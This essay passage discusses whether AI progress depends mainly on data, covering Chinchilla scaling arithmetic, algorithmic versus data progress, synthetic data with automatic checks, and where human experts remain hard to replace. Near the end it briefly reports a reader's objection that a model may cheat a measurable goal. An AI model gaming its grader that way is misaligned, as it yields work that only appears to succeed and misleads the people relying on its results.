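*The Jagged AI Frontier is a Data Frontier* describes the same pattern in particular subjects. Models became good at programming early because developers had published so much of their work, including corrections and the arguments about them. Developers record over a billion changes a year in the some 28 million public code repositories. Models improved at mathematics later, once companies had gathered enough mathematical data, up to a trillion tokens for one Qwen model, part of it synthetic. The paper argues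 that models lag in laboratory science because published papers leave out most of the failed experiments and discussions that led to their results.

The essay's conclusion that there are no notable signs of generalisation is too strong. Korniak and colleagues' robots improved on tasks they had never practised, and AI models have settled mathematical questions whose answers were not in any training data. The narrower claim that models are strongest where relevant data is plentiful fits the earlier experiments well.

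### How much data a larger model could save

Larger models learn more from each token, so one might hope that sheer size would eventually make up for missing data. Patel tests this idea with the formula from the Chinchilla paper, which DeepMind published in 2022:

loss = E + A/N^0.34 + B/D^0.28

Loss measures how badly a model predicts text. N is how many adjustable numbers the model has, D is how many tokens it is trained on, and E, A and B are constants. The second term is the part of the loss that a bigger model would remove, and the third is the part that more data would.

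Training takes computing power roughly in proportion to N × D. On a fixed budget, making the model 1% larger therefore means using about 1% less data. The first change cuts the size term by 0.34%, and the second raises the data term by 0.28%. At the best split the two effects cancel out:

0.34 × size term = 0.28 × data term

So the size term is about 0.82 times the data term, and together they are 1.82 times the data term.

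An infinitely large model would have no size term. It could reach the same loss with a data term 1.82 times as large as before. Because that term shrinks only with the 0.28th power of D, the amount of data could fall by a factor of

1.82^(1/0.28) ≈ 8.5

Patel rounds this to about ten. A model that had needed 10 trillion tokens would still need about 1.2 trillion. He estimates that a person hears and reads about 200 million words by adulthood, roughly 6,000 times fewer.

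The reduction in data is larger for a model that did not start at the best split between model size and data. Companies often train a smaller model on extra data because it is cheaper to run. For a model trained on 100 times the best amount of data for its size, the same formula gives a reduction by a factor of about 140. Ten trillion tokens would become about 70 billion, still roughly 350 times a person's share.

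One objection is that people also learn from what they see and touch, which Patel thinks would raise their total to tens or hundreds of billions of tokens. He replies that people born blind or deaf miss much of this input and are no less intelligent. Another objection is that evolution did the equivalent of pretraining. But the human genome holds about three gigabytes, far too little to store a large model's adjustable numbers. It could store a good method of learning.

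The calculation follows from the formula, but it extends a curve fitted to real models to an infinitely large one, and it assumes that nobody finds a better way to learn. It also counts tokens regardless of who or what wrote them, so it supports the claim that current models need a great deal of data but doesn't show whether people must write it.

### Algorithms or data

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that algorithmic progress has been the main source of growth in models' capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released that year took fewer than 10²⁶ computing operations to train, including some that were ahead of all other models. His colleague Sam McCandlish also attributed many recent gains to better algorithms and not just more computing power, according to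 *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*, an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家.

Both Anthropic founders were comparing algorithms with computing power, not with data. Researchers usually measure algorithmic progress by how much less computation it takes to reach the same ability, and better data also reduces the computation needed. Anson Ho calls the term "algorithmic progress" a misnomer for this reason in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. If Kaplan uses it in the usual sense, he and Patel could both be right, even though they seem to disagree.

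Beren Millidge's *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) argues that few purely algorithmic changes in the preceding three years had a massive effect. His main exceptions are reinforcement learning with checkable answers and an extra training stage after pretraining, and he thinks both depend vitally on their datasets. Ho finds much of this persuasive but doubts it explains everything, because some studies that tried to exclude synthetic data and copied models still found very fast progress. He also suggests that some new designs save more computation as models grow. In one comparison, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as an older type of network at a small scale and 26 times as efficient with 30 times the computation.

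In the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Jerry Han, a student at Princeton, tried to separate the effect of better text from that of better training recipes. They took a published recipe and a public collection of text for each of several years from 2019 to 2025, trained small models on different combinations, and tested them on ten fairly easy sets of questions. Changing the text from the 2019 to the 2025 version had the same effect as using 12 times as much computation, while changing the recipe had the same effect as using 3.7 times as much.

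The experiment is good evidence that data matters, at least for small models. Patel and Han note that careful selection may matter less for large models, which have room for more mediocre text, and that newer recipes were valuable mainly because they made very large training runs possible. Breadth also counted for little in their test. The Pile, a collection that includes patents, legal opinions and medical papers, did worse than a much smaller set of ordinary web pages, probably because the questions were about ordinary web prose. An airline worried about rare requests might rank the two collections differently.

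Patel and Han's results do not support the claim that human-made data is scarce. Most of the collections were different selections from the same web pages, and they improved without any new writing because researchers got better at extracting and filtering the text. Patel and Han did not test synthetic text or examples written by paid experts.

Kaplan's figures show how much models can gain after pretraining. The table gives some of these figures for OpenAI's models, taken from IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*. The scores are from Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

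| Model | Loss after pretraining | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 predicted text almost equally well, but o3 scored 22 points higher. GPT-4.5 predicted text better than both but scored well below o3. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that three versions of Claude Sonnet with nearly identical losses scored 130, 133 and 140, and notes that the scores came from different test set-ups.

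Kaplan attributes such gains to reinforcement learning, an algorithm that needs tasks for the model to attempt and a way to grade the attempts. Patel regards it as a way of making data, since a computer generates many attempts and the grader picks out the good ones for the model to learn from. The figures are consistent with both descriptions. How much people contribute depends on who writes the tasks and what does the grading.

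### Synthetic text and automatic checks

A program can grade some of a model's attempts without human help. If a model fixes a bug, the software's existing tests show whether the fix works, and a proof checker can check a mathematical proof. The developer can then train on the successful attempts. *The Jagged AI Frontier is a Data Frontier* gives such verification as one of two reasons why synthetic text can be useful. The other is grounding, which means giving the model a source, such as an encyclopedia article, so that it has particular facts to write about. Text generated with neither tends to be repetitive, as the lighthouse stories were.

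The airline could base its synthetic messages on the current baggage rules and a list of 500 awkward objects with their measurements. A program could check whether each reply applied the limit correctly. This would cover the cello, the marlin and the grandfather clock at little cost, somewhat like Waymo's simulations of rare driving scenes. It would miss anything passengers travel with that nobody had put on the list, such as falcons.

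A model can learn from practice against a checker only if it sometimes succeeds. If it solves a task in 1% of attempts, it has about a 95% chance of at least one success in 300 attempts. If it succeeds once in a million attempts, that chance is about 0.03%. Patel's June essay gives this as the reason companies still buy so many worked examples from experts. A few demonstrations can raise the success rate from near zero to low, which is enough for the model to learn from practice without more demonstrations.

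Once one model has a skill, other models can learn it from that model's output with far less computation. In Ho's example, the small language model DistilBERT kept 97% of its teacher's abilities with about 3% of the computation. Expert work may therefore be needed only once for each skill, although the copied model also lacks whatever its teacher never learned.

Mathematics is the strongest example in favour of automatic checks. Patel (2026) recalls in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that models could not reliably add four-digit numbers in 2023. They won gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025, and in the autumn of 2026 an OpenAI model solved one of the Millennium Prize problems in 88 hours. People could not have supplied a worked solution to that problem, because nobody had one, but they did supply the mathematical literature, the question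 and the rules of proof.

### Patel's change of forecast

These results helped change Patel's forecast. Earlier in 2026 he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In November he wrote that AI would match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030.

He was also impressed by evidence that AI is already speeding up AI research. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates models, spent three months inside Anthropic and concluded that the company was progressing twice as fast on well-defined tasks as a year before, mostly because it used AI. Anthropic reported that Claude led more than 26% of its research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February.

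Patel's argument depends on AI research resembling the parts of mathematics that models do well. A researcher can measure whether a change makes training more efficient, so a model can try thousands of changes and keep the ones that work. Patel quotes the philosopher Toby Ord's objection that there is little evidence of models coming up with powerful questions or opening new fields. He thinks this matters less in AI research, where companies mostly want methods that work and have needed little new theory.

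Patel still believes that data matters. In a follow-up, *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) says that pretraining data has improved through better filtering and better synthetic text, and that machine-learning researchers can do both without expertise in medicine or law. If so, an AI that can do machine-learning research could improve the data too. His experiment with Han supports only the claim about filtering, and it does not apply to the later stages of training, where his June essay had said the experts were needed.

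One reader, Cindy Wu, objects that most of the difficulty lies in turning a vague goal into something a program can measure without the model finding a way to cheat. Patel answers that general measures exist, such as how quickly a model masters a video game it has never seen, and that methods invented for one subject have often worked in others. This is a good answer for AI research, but it helps less with skills that nobody can measure well. Patel himself says that GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems but can't be his video editor.

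### Where people are still hard to replace

High pay doesn't necessarily mean there is a shortage. A doctor who works for Mercor told Fast Company that the hourly rate matched his pay as a physician, so the company may simply be paying the going rate for a doctor's time. Mercor's chief executive says that demand is three to four times what the company can supply, but a seller has an interest in saying so. The spending shows that AI companies expect the examples to be worth more than they cost, but not that progress would stop without them.

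The need for people also varies by subject. In mathematics and programming, automatic checks now do much of the grading. No such check exists for a psychiatrist's judgement about a case or a lawyer's view of a contract, and experts in these fields often disagree. Forethought, a research organisation, considers it plausible that a lack of data will delay the automation of AI research, and says that limited data already somewhat reduces the gains from larger pretraining runs. It places expertise in thousands of separate occupations at a later stage, when AI learns from data specific to each one.

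A model cannot learn by practising an arbitrary fact such as a baggage limit introduced yesterday, but one employee can write the notice in a minute. Other knowledge would take years to write down. An experienced check-in agent knows, for example, which of a hundred strange requests usually lead to trouble at the gate, and the archive holds only part of that knowledge.

The most useful measurement would compare how much a model improves when a developer spends the same sum on expert examples, synthetic examples or computing power. It would test the model on kinds of input that none of the three was designed to cover. Patel and Han's list of questions for others to investigate includes the value of new high-quality data and the effectiveness of synthetic data. The companies that buy expert examples could probably answer much of this from their own records.
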